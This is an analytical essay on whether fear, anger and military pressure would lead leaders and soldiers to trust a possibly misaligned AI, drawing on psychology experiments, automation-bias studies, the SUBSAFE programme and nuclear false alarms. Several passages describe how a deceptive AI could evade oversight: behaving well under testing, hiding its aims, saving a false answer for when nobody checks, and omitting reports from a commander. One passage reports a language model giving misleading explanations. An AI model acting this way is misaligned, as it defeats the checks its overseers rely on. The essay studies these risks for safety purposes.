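Albertson and Gadarian also found that anxious citizens placed more trust in political actors they considered expert and less in those they considered less expert. In their concluding chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, they add that party loyalty influences whom people see as experts. This conflicts with affective intelligence theory, which predicts that anxiety will weaken party loyalty or even replace it as a guide. Frightened leaders who regard independent AI safety testers as the experts will probably listen to them more closely than usual. If leaders instead see the company that built the system and the officers who use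 it as the experts, anxiety could make them more willing to accept an assurance that nothing is wrong.

Some unpleasant emotions reduce learning. In experiments, Clifford and Jerit (2018) varied what participants read about an infectious disease outbreak. Participants who were disgusted by the disease were less likely to learn crucial facts about it or look for more information. Software rarely provokes disgust, but the finding suggests that a strong reaction to a threat doesn't always improve attention to it.

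### Fear and anger after 11 September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists could test their ideas on people who faced a real enemy. That November, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who answered at home through their televisions. To manipulate emotion, the researchers used news clips about the attacks, some of which had provoked fear in pilot tests and others anger (Lerner, quoted in Schneier, *Security Perception*, 2008).

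Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, report that fear raised people's estimates of the risks they faced and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The pattern was the same whether the researchers induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 per cent of that gap.

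Angry people also generally supported tougher policies than frightened people did, even though they thought further attacks less likely, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the study, later drew on the team's research to caution that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed (Medical News Today, 2005). The same caution would apply to a leader who is furious with an enemy and has just received a new AI weapon. Of all these findings, the effect of anger on perceived risk best supports the discounting thesis, but the support is indirect because participants judged the danger from terrorists and were not asked whether America's own weapons were safe.

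The study also does not show that frightened people judge risk better. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people put the chance that terrorism would directly affect them in the next year at 20 per cent, and the chance for the average American at 48 per cent. Even the lower figure would have meant more than 50 million victims in a year. Lerner called this an overwhelming overestimation. Anger lowered the estimates, so the angry participants were probably nearer the truth. Fear seems to have made people quicker to expect danger, and in the winter of 2001 most of these were false alarms.

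Fear of one danger might also leave people's judgments of other dangers unchanged. In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) used a single survey to compare people's estimates of five terror-related events and three routine risks, such as ordinary violent crime. Estimates of the terror risks were related to whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but estimates of the routine risks were not. Living through a war might likewise not change how leaders think about their own AI.

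That finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which unrelated anxiety made Democrats more ambivalent about Obama. The experiment is better evidence that anxiety can spread from one subject to another, because the survey only compared people in different places, who may differ in other ways. But the survey concerned a real attack and a real enemy, and the effect of distance did not extend beyond terrorism. It would be rash to assume that a leader's fear of an enemy will make him fear his own AI too, unless he connects the two, for example because he suspects the enemy has tampered with it.

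### Which emotion an enemy evokes

If anxiety and anger have different effects, it matters which one an enemy provokes. In *Emotional Responses Shape the Substance of Information Seeking under Conditions of Threat*, Coan, Merolla and colleagues draw on appraisal theories, which explain emotions by how people interpret their situation. People tend to feel afraid when they are uncertain what will happen and think they have little control, and angry when they can blame a person or group for a definite harm and think they can do something about it. Terrorism provokes both emotions, because the attacks are deliberate but nobody knows where the next one will come. Which emotion dominates can depend on how leaders and the media describe an attack.

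By this reasoning, a hostile army that shells a border town should mainly provoke anger, while an enemy who might be preparing a surprise attack should provoke more fear. A misaligned AI should be more likely to provoke anxiety than either, since it is unfamiliar and nobody can be sure that anything is wrong. But a leader would first have to notice the possible problem, and an angry leader is likely to be focused on the enemy. Anger also prompts people to look for someone to blame. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, another report on the post-attack research, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that angry Americans gave more causes for the attacks than sad ones did. If a weapon failed in a strange way, an angry leader might therefore look for a saboteur when the fault was in the software.

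Evidence from France suggests that anger entrenches old attitudes. *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies* (Marcus, Valentino and colleagues, 2019) examined support for the far-right Front National in a period that included the two terrorist attacks of 2015. Anger strengthened the influence of people's existing ideology and authoritarian leanings on their support for the party. Fear weakened that influence, although many politicians and scholars assume that fear drives voters to the far right. An angry leader who has always trusted military technology should therefore trust his AI more firmly. But one who has always disliked taking advice from machines should become more hostile to it, so even anger does not always favour wrongful trust.

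Anger may also redirect a search without reducing it. Coan and colleagues tested this on 303 adult volunteers from California, New Jersey and Tennessee who were not in college. Some watched a mock news story about past al-Qaeda attacks and the possibility of more. The researchers then asked some of these viewers to write a few sentences about why terrorism made them angry, and others about why it made them afraid. Afterwards, everyone followed a fictional presidential campaign on a computer, which recorded what they chose to read.

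People who had watched the terrorism story looked for information relevant to terrorism. Those who were angry turned sooner to candidates' aggressive policies, while fear drew more attention than anger to defensive ones. In an earlier experiment by Timothy Ryan, which Coan and colleagues describe, an advertisement designed to make people angry prompted more online information seeking than one designed to frighten them. These results conflict with Valentino's finding that anger reduces search. Coan and colleagues suggest that angry people may search when it is easy and they have little else to do, but may prefer to act when they can.

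A leader busy with a war may not ask about his AI at all. If he does, anger may lead him to ask how many targets it can find, while fear is more likely to make him ask about weaknesses in his defences, which could include the AI. The experiment did not offer participants anything to read about whether they could trust their own side's weapons, so it cannot show whether frightened people would have chosen to read about that.

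### From citizens to leaders

All of these studies concern the public, and there are good reasons to think that leaders would behave differently. Participants in Coan's study could search by clicking on a headline, but checking a targeting AI properly might require taking it out of service for a week, which gives leaders a much stronger reason not to look. The participants also received the same 30 dollars whether or not they chose their candidate well. A leader who chooses badly may lose a war, so he has a stronger reason to overcome his first reaction.

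It is uncertain whether higher stakes would help. *The Influence of Incidental Emotions on Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments on choices under risk and uncertainty, found that different emotions had different effects, partly in line with the appraisal theory behind Lerner's predictions. The financial consequences of the choices did not alter these effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that people ignore their emotions when a decision is important. But laboratory experiments involve small sums of money, which are very different from the military losses a leader could face.

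Leaders may also be less anxious than the public. They have more control over events, and a sense of control tends to go with anger. Experienced commanders may find war familiar, and affective intelligence theory predicts that people rely on habit in familiar situations. Officials who are new to war may be the most anxious, but they are also the least likely to know which questions to ask.

In an experiment, the anxious person does the searching, but a president relies on staff. His anxiety improves the search only if he orders them to investigate and they feel free to report what they find. A testing office that checks every system each month will do so however he feels, unless he closes it. Fear could even reduce the information he receives if his officials learn, as Stalin's did, which reports he does not want.

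Experiments are also hard to compare with war because an induced emotion may last for minutes, while a war can last for years. What was frightening in the first week may be routine by the tenth. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, followed Americans' judgements from late 2001 to late 2002 and found that these changed in ways consistent with people's reported experiences. A leader whose AI works well through months of fighting might similarly come to think it safer, though those months would be only weak evidence of its safety.

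Leaders may be subject to emotion too, since the basic mechanisms Marcus describes are supposed to belong to everyone. He complains that political scientists dwell on the public's failings and pay only brief attention to repeated signs of incompetence among elites. But the experiments cannot establish how strongly these mechanisms affect a president with a large staff and a war to run. A West Point study of trust in AI advice comes closer to the people who would use such systems. The best evidence about leaders themselves is what they asked for and decided at the time. Medical News Today quotes Fischhoff's advice to judge past decisions from historical records and not from memory. That advice applies especially to leaders, who have reputations to protect when they write their memoirs.

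## Experiments on whether soldiers trust AI advice

Soldiers who use an AI in wartime mostly have to decide whether to act on individual recommendations, often within seconds and only minutes apart, rather than whether to trust the AI in general. Researchers have simulated these decisions with members of the public, officer cadets and serving soldiers. If the discounting thesis is right, people who depend on an AI in a fight should be slow to doubt it.

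### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it when it is right. They resemble wrongful trust and wrongful suspicion, but concern single pieces of advice rather than the decision to keep or withdraw a whole system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. A gunner makes an error of commission if he shoots at an airliner because his computer misidentifies it as a bomber, and an error of omission if he ignores an approaching bomber because the computer raised no alarm.

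Automation bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total. In both, the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification failed in units that normally left the system on its automatic settings. Algorithm aversion played a part in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

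A machine's reliability can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more such errors when a machine had always been highly accurate than when its accuracy had varied. An AI that did good work for months while hiding its aims would give its users the same reason to stop checking.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

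In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right than one described as still in testing, though participants had no way of knowing this.

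Trust in the AI followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, named after the finding that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their understanding of it. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after hearing from it, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a shift from aversion to excessive trust to sensible caution.

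That interpretation goes beyond what was measured, because people who often change their answers accept good advice as well as bad. The fall at the upper end also depends on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly during practice. With the algorithm's help, those who knew least about AI were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most.

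General distrust of AI seems to have made people less responsive to evidence about a particular system. Participants whose trust in AI was below the median paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, while more trusting participants followed a tested algorithm substantially more often than an untested one. A minister who dislikes AI might similarly ignore a good safety record. He would quickly remove a treacherous system, but he would be poor at distinguishing it from a sound one.

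### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought officers might be more prone to automation bias than the public, because a fast-moving battlefield presses them to hand decisions to machines. This reasoning resembles the part of the discounting thesis about need.

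The results went in the opposite direction. The researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, and adjusted their estimate for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which participants followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which participants rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
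| Adjusted probability of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The adjusted probabilities are about twice the raw percentages, most likely because the raw percentages are out of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

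The figures for rejecting good advice are harder to believe. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, the paper's count of 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. But many of them must have identified the aircraft correctly before the advice arrived, so the count probably includes cadets who agreed with the AI from the start. This makes Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups much less secure than the finding that cadets resisted bad advice.

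It is unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. The public may have been guessing, since they scored only 52 per cent in practice with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets' training in AI is another possible explanation, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for group. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

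Cadets also responded to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. (The paper's descriptive tables give higher overall rates of switching, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets switched less often on those figures too.)

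Telling the cadets that the AI was still in testing was a mild warning, and they heeded it. That counts a little against the discounting thesis. But the cadets lost nothing by heeding the warning, because they could look at the picture and decide for themselves. A commander who needs 1,000 targets a day cannot inspect every one, so heeding a warning would be much harder for him.

Kahn and colleagues also compared cadets' opinions of AI with the public's, subtracting the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored 36 on whether AI is dangerous, while the public scored 16. Cadets scored minus 7 on whether AI is more accurate than humans, while the public scored 27. But cadets scored minus 33 on whether AI is "sinister", while the public scored 7. Cadets seem to worry that AI will make mistakes and cause harm, but they rarely attribute malice to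 it. An officer with these opinions might check an AI's targets carefully without wondering whether it was working against him.

The comparison between cadets and the public has several weaknesses. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets were tested, and many people gained experience of AI in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Participants who kept their own answer may have done so because they were confident in their eyesight, not because they distrusted the machine. Nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

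More important for the discounting thesis, the researchers did not vary the enemy or the stakes. Every participant knew that some aircraft belonged to an adversary, and nobody suffered for a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cadets would have trusted the AI's advice more or less in a real war.

A soldier's own caution may also matter less than his orders. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Such a rule is sometimes wise. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies that part better than they do. With a misaligned AI, the same kind of order would deny even a sceptical soldier the chance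 to catch the problem, so the beliefs of the leaders who write the procedures would matter more than his.

### Advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration* summarizes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put its 113 participants under more pressure. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had less than two minutes to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

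Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter controlled their content. One group received sensible assessments in all four crises, while another received one that was obviously wrong because it rated a calm situation as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The crisis was modelled on the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile alarm in 1983. Among participants whose AI had always given sensible advice before, 31.4 per cent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail.

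In this study, people under threat trusted a machine too much, and four good assessments were enough to gain their trust. But the study is small. The difference in how many people launched with a reliable AI and without one is about eight, and 68 per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to an apparent expert rather than to a machine in particular. The advice was also a warning about the enemy. Someone ready to believe that North Korea is about to attack might accept that warning from any source, which would tell us little about how they would treat a warning about the AI itself.

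Seeing the AI fail once was enough to remove the automation bias. Participants who had seen the mistake no longer reliably raised their own estimates when the AI sounded the alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people under threat keep trusting a faulty system. They may have overreacted, because the AI's advice had been sensible in three of the four earlier crises. Ignoring the AI happened to be right in the fifth crisis, but it could have been disastrous in a real attack.

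The failure was also unusually clear, because participants saw the AI's assessment and then learned what had happened. An engineer's report of strange log entries is much less vivid, and a commander may never find out whether the engineer was right. The experiment did not test whether a verbal warning would have the same effect as seeing the AI make a mistake.

### Serving soldiers and higher stakes

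A study of a larger group of military personnel suggests that they are suspicious of AI advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers note that this contradicts widespread fears of automation bias.

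Under the signal-detection rule, soldiers should be more cautious about deadlier strikes if a mistaken strike does more harm and holding fire is no more dangerous than before. In a war for survival, holding fire can be very dangerous, so the rule might then favor more trust in the AI. The Israeli result therefore suggests that soldiers respond to the consequences of a mistake, but it does not establish how they would respond to a stronger enemy.

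When the system explained its recommendations, the soldiers were less averse to its advice and considered it more thoughtfully. Such explanations are useful if they are true, but a second part of the nuclear experiment suggests they may not be. In it, two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, replaced the human participants. After receiving the AI's false alarm, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs, although it had never launched in that crisis without the AI's advice. *AI-nuclear integration* reports that in five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5's explanation cited the early-warning data and did not mention the advice. These explanations were misleading even though nobody had trained the model to mislead. A commander who trusts an AI because it explains itself well could therefore be trusting a false account.

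### Whether a rival changes trust

Senior officers have more influence than cadets over which systems an army adopts. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service, for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at once and estimates how much each one matters. Each officer read nine accounts of the Army using a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled from 0 to 1.

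Officers trusted the technology more when it was highly precise. International regulation raised their trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared with humans. The highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, while a high contribution to the mission raised it by only 0.05 compared with a medium one. These last two effects are not directly comparable, because casualties ranged from almost none to very many, while the contribution rose by only one level. Even so, officers thinking only about victory would presumably have cared less about oversight and civilian deaths than these officers did.

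Lushenko also varied which other country had adopted the technology, but officers' trust did not reliably differ between China, Russia, a US ally and a partner. He had expected officers to trust the technology more if an adversary was using it too, as they might if they feared losing an arms race. Some instead said they were less confident when an adversary had it. One worried that China might have developed ways to counter it, so for him rivalry was a reason to look for weaknesses in his own side's AI.

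This result is some of the more direct evidence on rivalry and trust, but the lack of a peaceful scenario for comparison is a serious gap, since every officer imagined a war with a powerful enemy. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in a war of this kind. The officers were not uniformly suspicious, however, as most of the average ratings in the 2026 paper are above the middle of the scale.

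Danger to one's own side may also matter. Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. This preference for the more familiar option when lives were at risk fits the prediction of threat rigidity, although a remotely piloted drone is not an AI. The same preference would favour an AI only once an army was used to one.

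People can support using a technology without trusting it. According to Lushenko, Horowitz found in 2016 that international competition can increase public support for developing and using fully autonomous weapons. People may want such a weapon because an enemy might have one, whether or not they think it is safe. Officers may reason similarly. Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they do not trust, so suspicion alone may not protect an army.

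### Mistakes and deception

All these experiments concern machines that are sometimes wrong, but an AI that deceives its users would be wrong in a different way. Suppose an honest program misidentifies 5 per cent of aircraft at random. A soldier who checks 100 of its answers should find about five mistakes and can learn how far to rely on it. A misaligned AI could answer all 100 correctly and give its one false answer later, when a great deal depended on it and nobody would check, so the soldier's records would make it look more reliable than the honest program.

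Responding to test results would not necessarily protect the cadets either, because a misaligned AI may be good at passing tests. It might then fool the officers who paid most attention to the results.

Checking would still limit what such an AI could do. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could see the evidence, and cadets usually noticed when the AI contradicted it. An AI that lied about things its users could see would risk being caught in the same way. It would be less likely to be caught if it left things out, for instance by never showing a commander the report that would have changed his mind. The commander would then be making an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

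Overruling a machine is also much easier than giving it up. A cadet who rejects an AI's identification of one aircraft can accept its next one ten seconds later. A leader who hears that his AI may be misaligned has to judge the whole system, usually on the word of someone whose motives he may doubt. If he withdraws the AI needlessly, he could lose a campaign. To test the discounting thesis more directly, an experimenter could give participants an AI they need to win, threaten some of them with a dangerous enemy, and then have an engineer give all the participants both true and false warnings about the AI.

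## Caution in armed forces: attitudes, safety programmes and false alarms

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from armed forces that have had to judge their own dangerous machines while facing an enemy. Officers have often been slower than politicians to recommend force, and crews on duty have disbelieved their own computers when the screens showed a nuclear attack. The discounting thesis, by contrast, suggests that armed forces would keep using whatever machines they had.

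### Officers and the use of force

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared the advice American presidents received from military officers and civilian officials. Officers were seldom more eager than civilians to send troops in, but once the fighting started they usually wanted to use more force, and sooner. Presidents were most likely to follow military advice when officers advised staying out.

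Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found a similar pattern in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). Between 1816 and 1992, the United States started fewer military disputes when more of its leading politicians were veterans, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. The book's abstract also cites the debate over invading Iraq, when top officers appeared reluctant and the most hawkish voices in government were civilians. The historical correlation is only suggestive, because the share of veterans in politics rose and fell with major wars, which also changed much else about American foreign policy.

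So officers who are cautious about entering a war may not show restraint once they are fighting it. This weakens the hope that cautious officers will catch a misaligned AI, because a commander is likely to hear a warning about it when the war is already under way. Some scholars think that armed forces are pessimistic about future wars in peacetime but become falsely optimistic about the war they are in. An optimistic commander has less reason to read an engineer's report about odd log entries.

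Soldiers are not always cautious about entering wars either. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start conflicts than states under civilian control. Sechser suggests that officers under civilian control may be careful mainly because civilians can punish them for failed military ventures. Horowitz and Stam (2012) studied more than 2,500 heads of state and found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to start disputes. Leaders who had seen combat were not, except where civilian control was weak. If officers are careful because civilians control them, an officer's attention to a warning about his AI will depend on whether anyone can hold him responsible for ignoring it, and a president at war has few people above him who can.

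Officers' attitudes may also come from who joins rather than from what the army teaches them. Jost (2025) lists a paper, written with Kaine Meshkin and Robert Schub, called *Socialized Hawks: How Selection Explains Military Attitudes on the Use of Force*. The word "hawks" fits poorly with the picture of the reluctant officer. If selection explains officers' attitudes, military service will not reliably make people more careful.

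The pattern also varies from war to war. *Is the US military more intent on ending Ukraine war*, a 2023 opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, describes how generals chafed at the caution of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, while the Pentagon was reportedly more cautious than the White House about arming Ukraine. *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes the findings of cross-country studies as mixed.

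Cautious officers can influence policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argue that advisers' leanings on the use of force shape what the state does. But all these studies concern whether to fight, and we can infer little about an officer's view of his weapons from his view of a war. A general who opposed an invasion because it looked too difficult may want every weapon he can get once the president orders it.

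### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A naval court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Nobody has proved this sequence, and some analysts think an electrical failure came first.

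The Navy had received a warning before the accident. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that about 3,000 of Thresher's silver-brazed joints had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique and found 14 per cent substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were weak. But the shipyard was testing on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning the work could not hold up the ship, and she sailed with most of her joints untested. This is close to what the discounting thesis predicts. The Navy wanted its newest submarine at sea, the evidence of danger was statistical, and the Navy followed it up only as far as the schedule allowed.

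After the sinking, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive and, in December 1963, set out the certification requirements known as SUBSAFE. These cover the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the systems that bring it back to the surface if water gets in. The programme leaves out most other things that can go wrong on board, which keeps the number of parts small enough to check properly.

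Before certifying a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence" for each of these parts, meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. A welder's assurance that the joint is good does not count. The shipyard has to show which batch of metal the part came from, what the drawing specified, who did the work and what the inspection found. If a worker later opens a certified pipe, even to reach something behind it, he must document what he disturbed, and the yard must restore the certification before the submarine dives deep again.

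Authority is divided too. The manager responsible for delivering the submarine on time cannot waive a requirement alone; the engineers responsible for the technical standard and a separate safety office must also agree. Auditors inspect each submarine before certification and return to inspect the shipyards. This arrangement is almost the reverse of Hegseth's AI strategy, which gave a board the power to remove requirements that slow a project.

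Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the sixty years after Thresher, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy had postponed some of its safety work to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still unknown, so we can't tell whether certification would have saved it. SUBSAFE also can't account for all of the improvement, since submarine design and training got better too. But when USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005, the crew surfaced and brought it home, though one sailor died.

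This history suggests that a military can accept safety rules even while facing a dangerous rival. Thresher sank six months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was building missile submarines as fast as it could. The Navy still restricted how deep its submarines could dive, though this made them easier to find and kill. But the same navy had let Thresher sail, and it took the deaths of 129 people to change its behaviour in 1963. Even that change did not fully protect the crew of Scorpion, which the Navy let sail five years later.

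### Whether the same approach would work for misaligned AI

The wreckage of Thresher on the seabed proved that the submarine had failed, but damage from misaligned AI might be harder to recognise. If an AI left a crucial report out of a commander's briefing and he lost a battle, he would probably blame the enemy or his own judgement. Some AI failures are visible, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that hack killed nobody, and a government could regard it as one company's mistake. If the first unmistakable sign of misalignment were a catastrophe, a safety programme that started only after a disaster would also come too late.

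Organisations can reduce a danger without being certain of its cause. The US Navy did not know exactly why the submarine Thresher sank, but it fixed several weaknesses that could each have sunk her. AI developers could do the same with suspected causes of misalignment. But naval engineers knew how water gets into a submarine and could list the places to check, while no comparable list exists for an AI, whose aims are spread across billions of numbers.

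The checkable standard is the hardest requirement to carry over to AI. A misaligned AI, unlike a pipe joint, might behave better during an inspection than in use, so even an accurate test record that anyone could verify would not establish that the system was safe. Retraining an AI can also change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, so each update might require them to start certification again, whereas the Navy can recertify one pipe after a repair because the work does not affect the rest of the hull.

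People can fake test results even for steel. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, pleaded guilty in 2021 to falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She had done this for about thirty years before a colleague noticed the altered records. Similar fraud by an AI might be much harder to notice, particularly if a developer relied on one AI to evaluate another.

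Some parts of SUBSAFE would still work. A government could bar the officer who needs the system from waiving its safety tests, and require fresh approval whenever somebody gives an AI access to a new weapon. It could also certify what surrounds the AI, such as the switch that cuts it off from a launcher, since engineers can inspect a switch much as they inspect a pipe.

### False alarms at NORAD and in a Soviet bunker

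Crews who watch for nuclear attack may have minutes to decide whether their computers are right, compared with the months the Navy had to examine its pipes. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, policymakers worried during the Cold War that a false alarm from an early-warning system could start a nuclear war.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw data from the warning satellites and radars and found no missiles. The screens were showing data from a training scenario that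 had entered the live system.

Another false alarm occurred on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed a few incoming missiles, then hundreds, and the numbers kept changing without a pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors showed no attack, and its officers concluded that the computers were at fault. The alarm recurred three days later, and technicians eventually traced it to a faulty 46-cent chip.

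In both years the officers rightly distrusted the machine. They did act on the alarms, but only with steps they could undo, such as starting engines. Swets and colleagues recommended this approach, with different thresholds for actions of different severity. Afterwards NORAD kept its computers, but built a separate facility for testing software so that an exercise could not reach the live displays, and added checks on the messages its computers sent.

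On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. But Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, though he later said he had been far from sure. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

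Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate Petrov's part, since he could only report an attack, not order a response, and more senior officers would still have seen empty radar screens. But he clearly avoided the error of believing his own side's faulty equipment, even while facing an enemy his government feared.

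These cases are good evidence that soldiers can doubt a machine under great pressure, but weaker evidence that they can tell when to doubt it. Nobody launched a nuclear attack in those years, so a watch officer who rejected every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time. The officers were also doubting bad news, so, like the West Point cadets, they could distrust the machine without giving up anything useful.

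### Two machines in combat

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, because the crew overruled a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

The Navy's inquiry weakens the case that the crew distrusted the machine. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them and had transmitted a military code. Some of them seem to have believed they were reading this from their instruments. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare altitude readings on a smaller screen. The inquiry suggested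 that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

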